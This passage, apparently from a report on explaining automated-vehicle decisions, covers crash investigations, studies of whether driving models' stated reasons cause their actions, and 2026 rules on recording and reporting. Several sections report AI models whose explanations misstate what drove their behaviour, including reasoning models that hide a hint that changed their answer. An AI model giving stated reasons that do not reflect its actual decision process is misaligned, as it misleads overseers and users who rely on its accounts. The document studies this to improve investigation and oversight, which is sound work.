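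NHTSA received a copy of the video, the most important record, the same day. But Luu's notes show that the written report Cruise filed with the agency about an hour later did not mention the dragging. The ten-day report also omitted it, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it. Cruise first included the dragging in the report it filed on 2 November. A company can hand over an accurate recording and still mislead the people who receive it, particularly when the recording has nine panels and they believe they already know what happened.

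Some of what followed is still disputed. The DMV alleged that Cruise had played only part of the video and had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise's executives accepted that they had not explained that movement in the first meetings, but several employees said they had played the whole video. A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The law firm concluded, on the weight of the evidence, that Cruise had played or tried to play the full version, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

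That conclusion deserves some caution, because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials they had briefed. Still, it blamed Cruise's poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that executives were so intent on correcting early news stories, which wrongly said the Cruise car was the first to hit the woman, that they left out what the car did next. They never corrected their own account to the press, even after they had the full video.

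The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 driving systems in November. In December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalized for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Fortune (2024) reported that the company could be fined $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Cruise, whose chief executive had already left, accepted the law firm's conclusions in its statement on the findings and announced that nine other people had left because of its poor response.

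Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024) describes Cruise's later settlement with NHTSA, the federal regulator, whose standing order requires companies to report certain crashes within a day. NHTSA eventually closed its investigation into the cars themselves because Cruise had recalled the software and then gone out of business.

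### Key Largo: data recovered from the car

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to stop at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and wanted to know what Autopilot had registered in the seconds before the crash.

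The car had saved that information. Electrek (2025), whose account is hostile to Tesla but draws on the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes the car bundled video and other data into a single file, uploaded it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. The deletion is not in itself evidence of a cover-up, because Tesla's cars did this as standard practice at the time, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which cites the Washington Post. But the practice left Tesla with the only copy that was easy to find, so anyone in a dispute with the company would have to ask it for the data.

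Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, according to The Spokesman-Review. They hired Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer, and a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that the plaintiffs obtained the original hardware from the Florida Highway Patrol. The hacker had warned them not to simply switch it on. A computer that marks a file for deletion often leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them, so running it again could have destroyed the data they wanted.

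The hacker worked from a forensic copy in a Starbucks near Miami airport. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes the Washington Post's account that he needed minutes to find the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the file moments after the crash. The data showed that the system had registered the pedestrians. The plaintiffs had it made into a video reconstructing what the car's sensors had detected on the approach.

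The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence. Tesla acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. According to Michigan Public (2025), the company said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought the data was there. The recovered file proves that Tesla received the data and that its denials were wrong, but it can't show whether the people who made them knew that.

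On 1 August 2025 the jury returned a verdict of $243 million against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla called the verdict wrong, and a trial court's judgment can be appealed. The verdict concerns Tesla's liability for the crash, so it doesn't settle whether the company deliberately withheld the data. No one can tell how much the data influenced the jury. WSHB, a law firm analysing the case from the defence side, warns of the risk of punitive damages when a company's marketing seems to promise too much.

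Few people who sue a carmaker will find a hacker with the right experience. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman describes another possible source of data, a small memory card inside the car's main computer, behind the dashboard. The card may hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, but the data is in a proprietary format and very hard to extract. After a serious crash, he advises letting nobody touch the computer and documenting who handles the evidence.

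### What a basic recorder would have missed

Many cars have an event data recorder, which NHTSA defines as a device that stores data on a vehicle's movement, such as its speed, just before or during a crash. That data would not have been enough to explain any of these crashes. In Tempe, it would have shown that the car hardly slowed down, but not the software's changing labels. In San Francisco, it might have shown the car moving off again, but not that a woman was underneath. In Key Largo, the plaintiffs needed to know that Autopilot had registered the pedestrians, which speed data can't show.

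The cars had all recorded more than this, but some of the people who needed the information could get it much more easily than others. The NTSB was dealing with a company that supplied its data and answered questions about the design. Cruise's regulators could demand data and suspend a permit, but they first had to learn that there was something to ask about. The Benavides family had to prove that a record existed before they could use it, and their opponent had denied having it. Their position was much like CK's with her credit agency. A rule requiring carmakers to keep good records would have helped none of the three unless it also settled who could obtain those records and how soon.

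### The same crash with an end-to-end car

The Uber and Cruise systems passed named results between parts, so investigators could read the logs. If the car in Tempe had been end-to-end instead, with one network turning sensor data into steering and braking, it could still have recorded the sensor data, the commands it sent to the brakes and the video of the operator. Investigators would have known that the woman was within range of the sensors, that the car did not brake for her and that the operator was looking down. They could have made the same findings about Uber's staffing and supervision. The NTSB's statement of probable cause might hardly have changed, since it does not mention labels or tracking.

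But the middle of the timeline would have been missing, with no labels, predicted paths, or recorded moment when the software registered an emergency. The network might not have responded to the woman at all, or it might have responded as it would to a cyclist riding along the next lane. The recorded commands could be identical in both cases, yet a developer would have to correct different faults. Uber also would have had no one-second delay in the code to remove.

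Modular logs also have gaps. The Cruise car's log contained the prediction that the pedestrian would clear the car's lane in time, but not the reason the machine-learning model made that prediction. A developer would still know to examine that model rather than the braking software.

With an end-to-end car, investigators would have to run experiments to recover some of the information that a modular log records directly. They could start with replay, feeding the recorded sensor data back into the same network and checking whether it produces the same commands. For this they need the exact version of the software that was on the car, all the inputs, and anything the network had carried over from earlier moments. If the commands differ from the recorded ones, something is missing or wrong. If they match, investigators can use the system for further tests to find out why it produced those commands.

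They could then change one thing at a time, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot. They might remove the bicycle, brighten the road or move the woman to a crosswalk, and see whether the network brakes. If it brakes for her on a crosswalk but nowhere else, they have learned something close to what the NTSB learned from Uber's design. This would be laborious because each change has to look realistic and agree across cameras, radar and lidar for several seconds. If the network reacted inconsistently, like the one that had memorised moves in Amidar, that would suggest the car had never learned a general rule about people in the road.

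Replaying the recorded images becomes unreliable as soon as the network acts differently from how it did on the night of the crash. If it brakes earlier, the car falls behind its original position, and the images no longer match what its cameras would have captured. To find out whether the car would have stopped in time, investigators need a simulation that responds to its actions.

Both companies ran simulations after the Tempe crash. Volvo tested how its emergency braking, which was off during the crash, would have handled 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber tested the software it had revised by September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Each company was testing its own product, and neither company's simulations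 could show why the original software had failed. The results suggested that the crash was preventable, which is useful to investigators who have to recommend changes.

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. That assumption is convenient with a modular system, because an engineer can give the planning software a correct list of objects and test how it reacts. An end-to-end network has no point at which to insert such a list, so the simulator has to produce images and laser returns realistic enough that the network behaves as it would on the road. Investigators could check the simulator by first having it reproduce the original crash, but one that passes might still be wrong about a different path or a brighter street.

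Data from many cars can provide clues without a view inside the network, as in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's phantom braking, but they can't show what happened in a particular crash. Some driving models also produce text giving reasons for their actions. Investigators could log that text but would have to test it with the same experiments before relying on it.

Replay would also make an opponent more dependent on the manufacturer. The Benavides family's experts could learn what they needed from the recovered data. If the car had been end-to-end, they could have recovered every camera frame and still been unable to test why it didn't brake, because they would also have needed the version of Tesla's network that was running that night. By the time of the trial, six years later, many updates could have replaced it. A company would have to archive each version it put on the road. It would probably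 object that letting an opponent run one would expose its trade secrets. A court could address much of that objection by appointing an expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. The expert would run tests that both sides had proposed and report the results without releasing the network.

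## Driving models that state reasons for what they do

An end-to-end car leaves investigators no labels or predicted paths to read, but some driving models now write a sentence alongside the path they plan, such as "Nudge left because a stopped bus is blocking the right side of the lane." Here, a stated reason is any such sentence, whether the model writes it before, with or after the action. Stated reasons are easy to store, and anyone can read them. But they could badly mislead an investigator, because a model can learn to describe a scene and drive through it sensibly even if the description has little connection to the driving.

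### From attention maps to commentary

Early explanations of driving models were pictures. In 2017 Jinkyu Kim and John Canny at Berkeley trained a network to steer from camera images using attention, a set of weights that control how much each region of the image contributes to the steering. They displayed the weights as a heat map. A region can have a large weight and still make no difference to the steering, even though the map comes from inside the model. Kim and Canny therefore covered the highlighted regions one at a time, recalculated the steering angle, and dropped any region that had not changed it. This made an occlusion test, of the kind used to check heat maps, part of the method itself.

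A map can highlight a pedestrian without showing a passenger whether the car will stop for her. In 2018 Kim, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues had people watch dashcam videos and write down what the driver was doing and why. They collected more than 26,000 of these annotations and used them to train a model to write similar sentences about its own driving. The annotators had not been at the wheel, so the model learned from their guesses about the driver's reasons. Kim and colleagues knew that it might produce rationalisations that fit the driving but not the process behind it, so they trained the sentence generator to attend to the same parts of the image as the steering controller. That helps, but a sentence about a crossing pedestrian is still wrong if the controller was reacting to the white stripes under her feet.

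The Berkeley researchers also built models that took advice. A person could tell the car what to do or what to watch for, such as pedestrians ahead. This work was the basis for DARPA's finding that users trusted a system more when they could advise it. Advice is easier to check than an explanation, because people can see whether a car slows down when told to.

LINGO-1, a 2023 model from the London company Wayve, commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not control a car. Wayve trained it partly on commentary that expert drivers spoke while driving, so at least that commentary came from the people making the decisions. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, both drove and commented, and it could follow written instructions. Wayve tested LINGO-2 on public roads but acknowledged that the company still had to measure how well the model's explanations matched its decisions.

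### One model for the sentence and the path

NVIDIA describes a more recent system of this kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In the company's experiments, the model received two seconds of video from a wide-angle and a telephoto camera at the front of the car, along with the car's recent motion and sometimes a route. It wrote a short reason and then planned a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. In symbols,

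p(reason, path | scene) = p(reason | scene) × p(path | reason, scene)

where p is a probability and the bar means "given". The model first picks a reason that suits the scene, then a path that suits both the reason and the scene. This order allows the sentence to influence the path. It does not guarantee any influence, because the scene also appears in the last term, and the model can plan from the images as if the sentence were not there.

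NVIDIA built a training set of 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons for the car's actions. Some earlier datasets included reasons such as "sunny weather" for driving on, or events that had not yet happened when the decision was made. NVIDIA's annotators therefore worked in two stages. They first watched the two seconds before a decision and listed what might matter, such as a stopped vehicle or a red light. Then they watched the next six seconds, chose what the car had done from a fixed list of manoeuvres, and wrote a reason using only what they had listed in the first stage. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and large AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

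These labels are much better than vague remarks about the weather, but each is still an outsider's account of why a recorded car did something. They can't describe what the new model will compute when it drives. Even a model that imitates the labels perfectly will write what a careful annotator would have written, which may not be why the model acted.

To tie the model's stated reasons to its driving, NVIDIA added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and is rewarded for the better ones. One reward came from another AI model, which graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the reference label. A second was for consistency between the reason and the planned path. Software translated the path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", identified the intended actions from the reason, and gave 1 if the two matched and 0 if they didn't. A third reward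 was for safe paths. NVIDIA tried combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

| Training | Average path error | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Consistency of reason and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for good reasons and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
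| With all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Judging these models by their prose can be misleading. As the second row shows, when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons improved a great deal but matched the driving less often than before.

The rise to 0.85 is encouraging, but the consistency reward checks only the stated action, not the reason for it. If the model writes "Slow down for the pedestrian" but slows down because of a shadow, it still gets the full mark for consistency. The grader may approve too, if the reference label mentions a pedestrian. Neither reward depends on what made the model slow down. The model also scores 0 when the software can't recognise a manoeuvre in the sentence, so part of the gain may come from learning to use phrases that the software recognises.

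### Does the reason cause the action?

A model's stated reason can agree with its path because the reason influenced the path, or because the model derived both from the same images. In the second case, the reason matches the driving without affecting it, as a passenger's commentary might.

In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) feed the network's decision into the part that selects the reason, because, they argue, an explainer must first know what it is explaining. The reason therefore cannot cause the decision. It might still describe the cause correctly, but the researchers score it against human labels and a list of 33 sensible pairs of action and reason, which measures whether the network gives the reasons people expect.

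When a driving model writes its reason before planning a path, researchers have to test whether the reason affects the path. Suppose a bus has stopped at the kerb and sticks out into the car's lane. The model writes "Nudge left because a stopped bus is blocking the right side of the lane" and then plans a path that moves left.

**Edit the reason and watch the path.** The tester keeps the images, changes the sentence to "Nudge right because a stopped bus is blocking the left side of the lane", and has the model plan again. Any change of wording may shift the path slightly, so she also tries a paraphrase, such as "Move a little to the left to pass the bus." Say the reversed sentence shifts the path by 0.5 m on average and the paraphrase by 0.1 m. The effect of the meaning is then

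0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 m

She can judge whether that effect is large by blanking out the cameras. If this shifts the path by 4 m, the meaning of the sentence has a tenth of the effect of the images.

The tester removes the bus from the video, along with its shadow and reflections, then has the model write a new reason and plan a new path, and checks whether each one changes.

| New reason | New path | What it suggests |
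|---|---|---|
| No bus | Straight on | Both depended on the bus, though the reason need not have influenced the path |
| No bus | Still moves left | Something other than the bus was enough to move the path |
| Still cites the bus | Straight on | The path depended on the bus, but the sentence came from habit |
| Still cites the bus | Still moves left | Neither needed the bus, or the editing left traces of it |

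The tester trains a second model on the same drives but leaves out the written reasons. If the second model passes the bus just as well, writing reasons wasn't necessary to learn the manoeuvre. If it does worse, the reasons were useful in training, perhaps because they taught the first model to notice buses. That still wouldn't show that the stated reason affects the driving when the model is in use.

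In the first test, a car that obeyed the reversed sentence would drive into the bus, so a safe model should ignore it. The more completely a sentence governs the driving, the better it explains what the car does, but the more dangerous a mistaken sentence becomes. If reversing the sentence has little effect on the driving, the explanation is therefore less reliable, though the people in the car may be safer.

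### What researchers found in 2026

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applies the first two tests to four models. Two are versions of NVIDIA's system: an Alpamayo-R1 trained only on labelled examples, and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. The other two are AutoVLA and ORION.

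The table gives results for three of the models on the same set of real drives. The middle columns show how much further each edit shifted the path than a paraphrase did, as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras. For the last column, the researchers took the cases where a model had stated that it would go left or right and checked which side its planned path ended on.

| Model | Rewriting the decision | Deleting the reason | Path ended on the stated side |
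|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's sentences usually matched its driving, yet rewriting them had less effect than deleting them. One would expect this if the sentence and the path mostly agreed because they had a common source. Rewriting ORION's stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In Alpamayo-1.5 the meaning did matter, and two other ways of changing it had effects of at least 14%, compared with around 3% or less in Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their later training, so reinforcement learning may well have strengthened the link between the reason and the path. But Alpamayo-1.5 planned much the same path when the sentence was deleted, even though a false reason could push the path somewhat off course.

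Both Alpamayo models probably follow their stated manoeuvres more often than the last column suggests. Their paths ended on the stated side about as often as chance would predict, but NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift, after which a car that has crossed a lane line returns to its lane. A car that moves left around a bus and then returns may end up on either side of where it began, so a test of the endpoint could miss a manoeuvre carried out as stated. A turn or a lane change leaves a lasting difference, and AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of 7 m apart. For nudges, checking the car's position beside the obstacle would be a fairer test.

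For the second test, the researchers erased objects that the models had named as reasons, in more than 400 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The models' new explanations consistently dropped the missing object, so they did depend on the images. But the planned paths didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before.

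In *Lost in Fog*, the NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) disturbed the whole image instead of one object. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenes, first clean and then with noise, fog, darkness or glare added. The model's path deviated by 4.1 m on average when its stated reason stayed word for word the same, and by 21.8 m when the reason changed.

The researchers define the deviation as the square root of the summed squared differences at all 64 points, so these figures are not distances on the road. A path displaced by the same distance at every point would score eight times that distance (√64 = 8), so the two figures correspond to uniform displacements of about half a metre and 2.7 m. The researchers call any deviation above 5 m unsafe and enough to leave several lanes at highway speed, but a path displaced by a little more than 60 cm throughout would also reach that score.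 Under the heaviest noise, the average error relative to the path the car actually took rose only from 2.00 m to 2.30 m.

The difference between 4.1 and 21.8 is still large enough to be useful. In light noise, a changed reason flagged 79% of the deviations that the researchers counted as unsafe, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. In the heaviest noise, it flagged 63%, with false alarms in 27%. A car on the road has no clean copy of the scene for comparison, so a working alarm would need another method, such as watching for abrupt changes between successive sentences. The model's wording was as confident with a bad image as with a good one. In one case, it went from keeping its distance behind a vehicle to stating that "no critical agent needs attention".

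Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that this link is a correlation. The noise may have disturbed an early stage of the network that both the sentence and the path depend on. When they stopped the model from writing its reason, its average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. That is closer to a causal test, but the model had learned to plan after writing a sentence, so it may have done worse because the situation was unfamiliar. The researchers accept that they would need further controls, such as meaningless text of the same length.

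*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly about causes, using 7,285 questions about real street scenes. At a green light, for example, a model should recognise that the light is the reason the car can go, that a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if she stepped out, and that a parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for altered versions of the scenes. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and a model built to drive through what it sees may handle imagined scenes badly. Still, a buyer would be unwise to treat a model's correct answers as evidence that it drives well.

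Research on reasoning models in general suggests that a model's stated reasons can also omit what caused its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A driving model could similarly brake for a shadow but write only about a distant pedestrian. A tester could rule out the pedestrian as the cause by removing her from the scene, but would find the shadow's effect only by thinking to remove the shadow too.

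### What such reasons are good for

Writing reasons may improve the driving even if the reasons are poor evidence of what caused it. For the third test, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* compares the model with one trained on the same drives without reasons. Each model proposed six paths for a set of difficult scenes, and the best of the six was off by 0.994 m without reasons and 0.868 m with them, an improvement of 12%. A third model, which wrote only short action labels such as "steer left", scored 0.928 m, so action labels without reasons produced about half of the gain.

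In 75 simulated scenarios, where the model's decisions determined its next input, the car left the road in 11% of cases, down from 17%. NVIDIA also advertises a 25% reduction in close encounters, but the rate fell from 4% to 3%, with margins of error of two to three points, so the change could easily be chance. Writing a reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan, and a car at motorway speed travels about two metres in those 70 milliseconds.

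Manalu and colleagues describe a less favourable result from Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Planning could remain strong without generated reasons, and Song and colleagues concluded that the reasons were a by-product. This finding is compatible with the more favourable one if reasons help mainly in difficult scenes, or only when the labels are good.

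A developer can use a stated reason as a lead. Suppose a fleet of end-to-end cars brakes needlessly 5,000 times in a month. Without stated reasons, she has no obvious way to sort the recordings. If the stated reason mentions a pedestrian in 900 cases where the video shows nobody, she can start with those, look for what the scenes have in common, and edit the likely cause out of a few of them to see whether the car still brakes. She treats the stated reason as something to check, as the newsgroup researchers did with the word "Posting".

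In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined the quarter of disturbed scenes in which the path had deviated most. The stated action, its target or its reason had changed in 48.4% of them. In the rest, the explanation had stayed the same, so an investigator who read only the explanations would have missed a large change in the path. The researchers regard stated reasons as a partial warning signal that can suggest causes to an investigator but can't establish the root cause.

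Passengers have different needs, and researchers have studied them mostly in simulators. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested spoken messages in a car that could brake by itself. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them than with messages that announced only the action, such as "The car is braking." Messages with both led to the safest driving, but people liked them less. Na Du and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted an automated car more when it explained itself before acting than afterwards. A model that writes its reason before planning the path could explain a lane change in advance, but hardly emergency braking, because the passenger would feel the brakes before reading the sentence.

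In *What Did My Car Say?*, Robert Kaufman and colleagues (2024) tested how wrong explanations affect passengers. Their 232 participants took simulated rides in which the car drove identically whether its explanations were right or wrong. Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their opinion of how well it drove. That reaction is sensible if bad explanations are a sign of bad driving, but the results from 2026 suggest that the connection is often weak. Passengers who judge the driving by the explanations could also trust a car that drives badly but gives good explanations. The researchers in these studies supplied the messages, so the results don't show how people would respond over months of riding with a model that writes its own.

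## What rules for automated vehicles require to be recorded, shown and checked

An authority approving an automated car must judge how the car will drive on future journeys, so even a perfect account of one manoeuvre would help little. The authority needs evidence about the whole system before approval and reports of problems afterwards. In June 2026, governments agreed on the first worldwide rules for supplying both.

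### Adopted in June, still a draft in December

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, approved rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. The Forum voted on the same rules twice because countries belong to two different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which covers the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and the other members recognise that approval. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, each country decides whether to turn the rules into national law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes texts under the 1998 agreement as non-binding templates.

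The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 1958 agreement's 62 members (at least 13) object within six months of the official notice. That seems unlikely. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. Francois Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, expected them to take effect in January 2027.

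It covers systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. It does not cover driver assistance, so it would not have applied to the Tesla that crashed in Key Largo while on Autopilot.

### What a carmaker has to supply

A conventional vehicle rule sets a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely less on strict tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its safety case, and its reports once the cars are in use, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

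*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no numerical performance requirements in the January draft. The draft requires, for instance, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe, which Uber's test software in Tempe did not do. As a general standard, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

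It does this mainly through the safety case. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which the maker intends it to drive. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the maker breaks it into smaller claims, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night", until each is narrow enough for a test or a record to support. An argument links each piece of evidence to its claim and the small claims to the large one. A narrow domain makes this work easier. A car that drives only in daylight needs no evidence about pedestrians at night, although its maker must show that it will stop driving before dark.

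The maker must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling safety from development until long after sale. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company must check the system periodically. They would look for things Uber lacked, such as a formal safety plan.

The tests must include simulation, track driving and driving on real roads. The maker must show how far the authority can rely on the maker's simulations, and the authority may demand demonstrations or further tests. How much the tests reveal depends heavily on which situations the maker thinks to include. In May 2026 the animal advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among "other road users". The experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether a wider definition would oblige cars to respond to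 insects, and the experts put off the decision.

Each car must have a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. Sidley reports that the maker must protect the data from tampering, make them retrievable through an electronic interface in a standard format, and supply the information needed to interpret them. In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the Tempe crash, such images would have covered the whole period from when the software first detected the woman, but they would not have shown how it changed its classification of her, so investigators would still have needed Uber's logs.

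The working party that wrote the recorder rules agreed that the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, GlobalAutoRegs reports. People may also use the data to settle liability in claims like the Benavides family's, but this is a secondary use.

Once the cars are on the road, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and revise its list of hazards. How much the authorities learn will depend on which occurrences the maker must report. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". If the thresholds covered only collisions, the maker would not have to report that a car repeatedly braked for shadows unless a collision occurred.

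### Explaining a single decision

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) lists the main parts of the draft. Neither that list nor Sidley's longer account includes a general duty to explain individual decisions to a passenger or an injured person. The nearest equivalents are the maker's investigation of a reportable occurrence and the information that comes with the recorder. If an automated car brakes on an empty road and the driver behind is hurt, the maker may have to find out why, but it reports to the authority rather than to the injured driver.

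End-to-end driving systems make this harder because they leave no record of objects and plans. Japan asked governments and companies what such systems need. Its update, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports a common view that explainability and finding root causes are important. It also reports that the existing framework generally suits these systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case.

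That is reasonable for approval, since an authority can compare two cars by how often they crash or brake needlessly without knowing how either works inside. It is less convincing for investigation, because investigators can replay a crash only if the company kept the version of the network the car was using.

### Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, the careful and competent human driver, but adds two provisions relevant to the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States. It also makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold information it has a duty to provide, with heavier penalties if the offence is connected with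 a death or serious injury. A company that left the dragging of a pedestrian out of a required report, as Cruise did, would risk prosecution. In June 2025 the government said it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

The United States relies more on learning from crashes. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in place since 2021, requires companies to report a crash if such a system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they report less serious ones monthly.

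The longer deadline may have improved the reports, because a company knows more after five days. But Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within a day, so Cruise did not leave it out for lack of time.

Congressman Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The United States voted for the UN rules, but Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't copy them into its own regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN requirement that vehicles be "free from unreasonable risk" is neither unless the regulator adds tests.

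The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles largely to vehicle law. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, and the right to an explanation in Article 86, do not apply directly to the software that drives a car. But Article 109 obliges the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles. Those requirements include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The AI Act's effect on cars should therefore appear in amendments to vehicle regulations.

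### Levels of transparency for different people

An approval authority and a passenger need different information, and the engineering standard IEEE 7001 sets separate levels of transparency for each audience. The draft that Winfield and colleagues described numbers the levels for each audience from 0 to 5. The levels for users are shortened here, with the braking car as an example.

| Level | What the user receives | What that might mean in the braking car |
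|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No warning that false braking happens |
| 1 | Accessible information, with example situations and general principles | A page in the manual about shadows and false braking |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulated drive in which the car brakes for a shadow |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done | An answer to "Why did you brake?" |
| 4 | On request, a brief explanation of what it would do in a given situation | An answer to "Would you brake under that bridge?" |
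| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the circumstances | A spoken warning before the bridge, for drivers who want one |

The standard sets no minimum level. A buyer or regulator can use the levels to specify what a system must provide, and an assessor can use them to grade a finished system.

A good page in the manual may give passengers the cue they need, so a higher level is not necessarily more useful to them. A driving model that writes a sentence about each manoeuvre could appear to reach level 3 even if the sentence had no influence on the braking. Because the standard requires honesty, an assessor would have to test the sentence before awarding level 3.

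In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, as a flight recorder does. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and so to hold someone responsible. In a modular car, the internal states would include labels and predicted paths, but in an end-to-end car they would be long lists of numbers that few investigators could use without a copy of the network.

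### Which kinds of explanation could count as evidence

A carmaker writing a safety case may want to include the output of an explanation method, such as a heat map or a list of feature scores. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues ask whether such output is the right kind of evidence. Safety standards often require a chain of causes, and a ranked list of features, however accurate, does not show how one item leads to another.

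The rules for automated vehicles draw on four documents. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and adds a model of how AI errors become dangerous. In this model, a triggering condition, such as a shadow, activates a fault or weakness in the AI component and causes an error. The error spreads through the rest of the system, and the car behaves hazardously. ISO/PAS 8800 requires makers to look for such weaknesses and errors in their safety analysis, and treats explainability as a property that matters for safety.

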